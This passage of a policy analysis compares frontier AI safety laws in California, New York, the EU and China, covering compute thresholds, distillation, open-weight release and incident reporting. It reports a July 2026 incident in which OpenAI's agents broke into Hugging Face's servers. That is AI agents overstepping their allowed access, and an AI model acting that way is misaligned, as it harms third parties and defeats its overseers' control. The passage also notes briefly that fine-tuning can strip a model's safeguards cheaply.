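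SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who notices a danger outside their own job may have no protection under the law. The law covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not list conversations with an outside evaluator, like those at issue in OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak.

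### How California counts computation

Under SB 53, the operations used to train a model include those from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then updates it twice, using 2 × 10²⁵ each time, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The second update therefore makes it a frontier model, even though no single run exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold.

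The law's list does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models depends on capabilities extracted from American ones. If so, some of the computation behind those models took place in American data centres and does not count towards the Chinese developers' totals. The EU's count narrows this gap by including the computation used to generate artificial training data, but it leaves out the much larger amount used to train the stronger model.

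A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for every active parameter and every token. Active parameters are those the model uses at each step, and a token is a word or part of one. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek used about a thirtieth of California's compute threshold to train what was then one of the best open-weight models in the world. Its later models have probably used more.

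### Kaplan's statement about Claude

Even leading developers can release models that fall below the threshold. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used "considerably less". In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

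This does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded it. He also thinks Anthropic probably makes some versions by continuing to train earlier ones, in which case California's cumulative count could be higher than a figure for each version alone. But the law requires a release report only for frontier models, so it may have required none for several of the year's best Claude models. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but the law would not require another company to publish them for models below the threshold.

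A later entrant that matched one of those Claude models with the same amount of computation would not be a frontier developer, even with billions of dollars in revenue. It would first have to train as efficiently as Anthropic, and Kaplan's statement doesn't show that any follower can. But efficient methods tend to spread. Nesov guesses that techniques new in 2026 cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer using those techniques could match it with 10²⁶, and after another threefold improvement, with about 3 × 10²⁵. California's threshold would not change, so models as dangerous as the ones that worried the law's drafters would fall below it.

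Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would delay the problem by roughly two more threefold improvements, but it would also catch more harmless models in the meantime. Legislators could also write distillation into the definition. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did this, covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

Kaplan was discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures a result, so it reflects gains from more efficient training methods. But it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, which can include skill at writing code, and Kaplan sees drawbacks in using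 it as a limit. Outsiders could measure an open-weight model's loss if the developer published the version from before reinforcement learning, but for a closed model they would have to rely on the figure the developer reports.

### The EU's rules and code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based and whatever their revenue. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

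Heavier duties apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its abilities are comparable. The provider must test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

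Open-weight developers are exempt from most of the documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open licence and publish enough information about it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so publishing weights does not excuse a developer from the safety duties.

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the first list of signatories that August. No major Chinese developer was on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does. The Commission has warned that it may ask such companies for more information.

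Mistral's signature matters because the company broke its promise at Seoul to publish a safety framework. The code requires a framework for any model with systemic risk, but companies send it to the Commission and need not publish the full text. The legal duty may therefore have led Mistral to adopt a framework that outsiders cannot detect and its voluntary compliance scores do not reflect.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. After four months, it is too early to tell how the Commission will treat a developer that ignores it. For later entrants, that matters more than how it treats the companies that helped draft the code.

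### New York, Washington and China

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles SB 53 and has the same computation and revenue thresholds, but it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on safety frameworks and incident reports.

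The federal government has its own arrangement for reviewing models, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. In October the administration had still not published its framework, so it was unclear which models the arrangement covered, and even willing developers would have found it hard to comply.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to any company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of its model. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules deal largely with content, including political content. They cover DeepSeek and Moonshot regardless of either company's views on safety, but they don't apply to services that only people abroad can use. The government has planned a general AI law since 2023, but China still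 had none in late 2026.

| Law | What triggers the main safety duties | Does revenue matter? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, above $500 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, above $500 million | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | No | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
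| China's 2023 measures | A public service in mainland China | No | Fines under other laws, or suspension of the service |

### A small company releases frontier-level weights

Suppose a company in Singapore with 80 employees and $40 million in revenue publishes the weights of a model that matches the best closed models from a few months earlier. The model has 100 billion active parameters. Training it on 40 trillion tokens took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and reinforcement learning took about another 1.2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 3.6 × 10²⁵.

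The developer has no obligations under California's SB 53. If it had used three times as much computation, it would have had to produce a release report and incident reports, but not a safety framework, and the penalty clause would not have applied. China's measures would apply only if the developer offered a service there.

In the EU, the same developer has the full set of safety duties. Offering the weights for free still counts as putting the model on the market. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold and appoint a representative in the EU. If it does neither, it could be fined up to €15 million, more than a third of its annual revenue. The Commission might struggle to collect that from a company with no European office or assets, and an order to withdraw the model would not delete copies people had already downloaded. The developer could also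 forbid use of the model in the EU, in which case, under the Commission's guidance, the duties would pass to any company that built the model into a product and sold it there.

SB 53 places no duties on a company that hosts the weights, or runs the model and sells access to it, because that company did not train the model. EU law also leaves the model duties with the developer in most cases, though a host that turns the model into a chatbot has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. In China, the host would be the service provider and would need the security assessment. Regulators can often find hosts more easily than a start-up abroad, so it makes sense to give hosts some duties. But people can also run open-weight models on their own computers, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track.

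Suppose a user fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens to remove its safeguards, though far fewer can be enough. By the same rule of thumb, this takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The Commission's guidance treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original computation. A third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in this case, or 20,000 times what the user needed. California's vetoed bill had a separate threshold for fine-tuned models, which a California State Assembly analysis gives as the even higher 3 × 10²⁵. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must itself have used enough computation to exceed the threshold, so this user would not count as a frontier developer.

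None of these rules on models would therefore impose a safety duty on the person who removed the safeguards. Using the altered model to break into a computer would still be a crime, and DNA screening rules could stop some biological misuse at a later step, but neither would take the altered model out of circulation.

### Burden, paperwork and outdated rules

Some critics worry that safety laws will drive small firms out of business, since much of the cost of compliance is fixed. SB 53 avoids this by applying its main duties only to companies above a revenue threshold, but this exempts a small company with a dangerous model. The cost of compliance can also be small compared with the cost of training. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the Singapore company spent about $50 million on computation. Safety testing that cost $1 million would add 2%.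 A company that can raise $50 million can probably raise another $1 million, though it may find it harder to hire people who know how to do the tests.

A more serious objection is that these duties amount to paperwork. SB 53 punishes a large developer for breaking its own framework, which rewards vague promises, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a framework that promised only "appropriate safeguards". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

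*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the design as a way to gather evidence. Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them choose their own precautions but requires them to disclose their reasoning, which gives officials material to check. AEI similarly argues that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. This is a fair defence of a first law, but it depends on somebody doing the checking. Otherwise, written promises may change little, as with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. California has since passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems.

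An incident in July 2026 exposed a gap in SB 53. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's incident categories require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe, and a break-in that only exposes data causes none of these. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, says Newsom made a mistake in choosing the narrower law. In Congress, Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the incident by seeking to add language on containing models to the proposed FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

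Lawmakers can plan for such surprises. From 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new law.

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop stronger safety plans, and they made their recommendations in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes baseline standards that the state would set for all AI companies, and compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training and use. If the legislature agreed, the rules could cover small developers that SB 53 leaves out. The state would also gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Such an order could work for a model on its developer's servers, but not for weights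 that thousands of people have already downloaded. To prevent harm from an open-weight model, California would have to test it before release, which means it would need advance notice even from a developer in Singapore.
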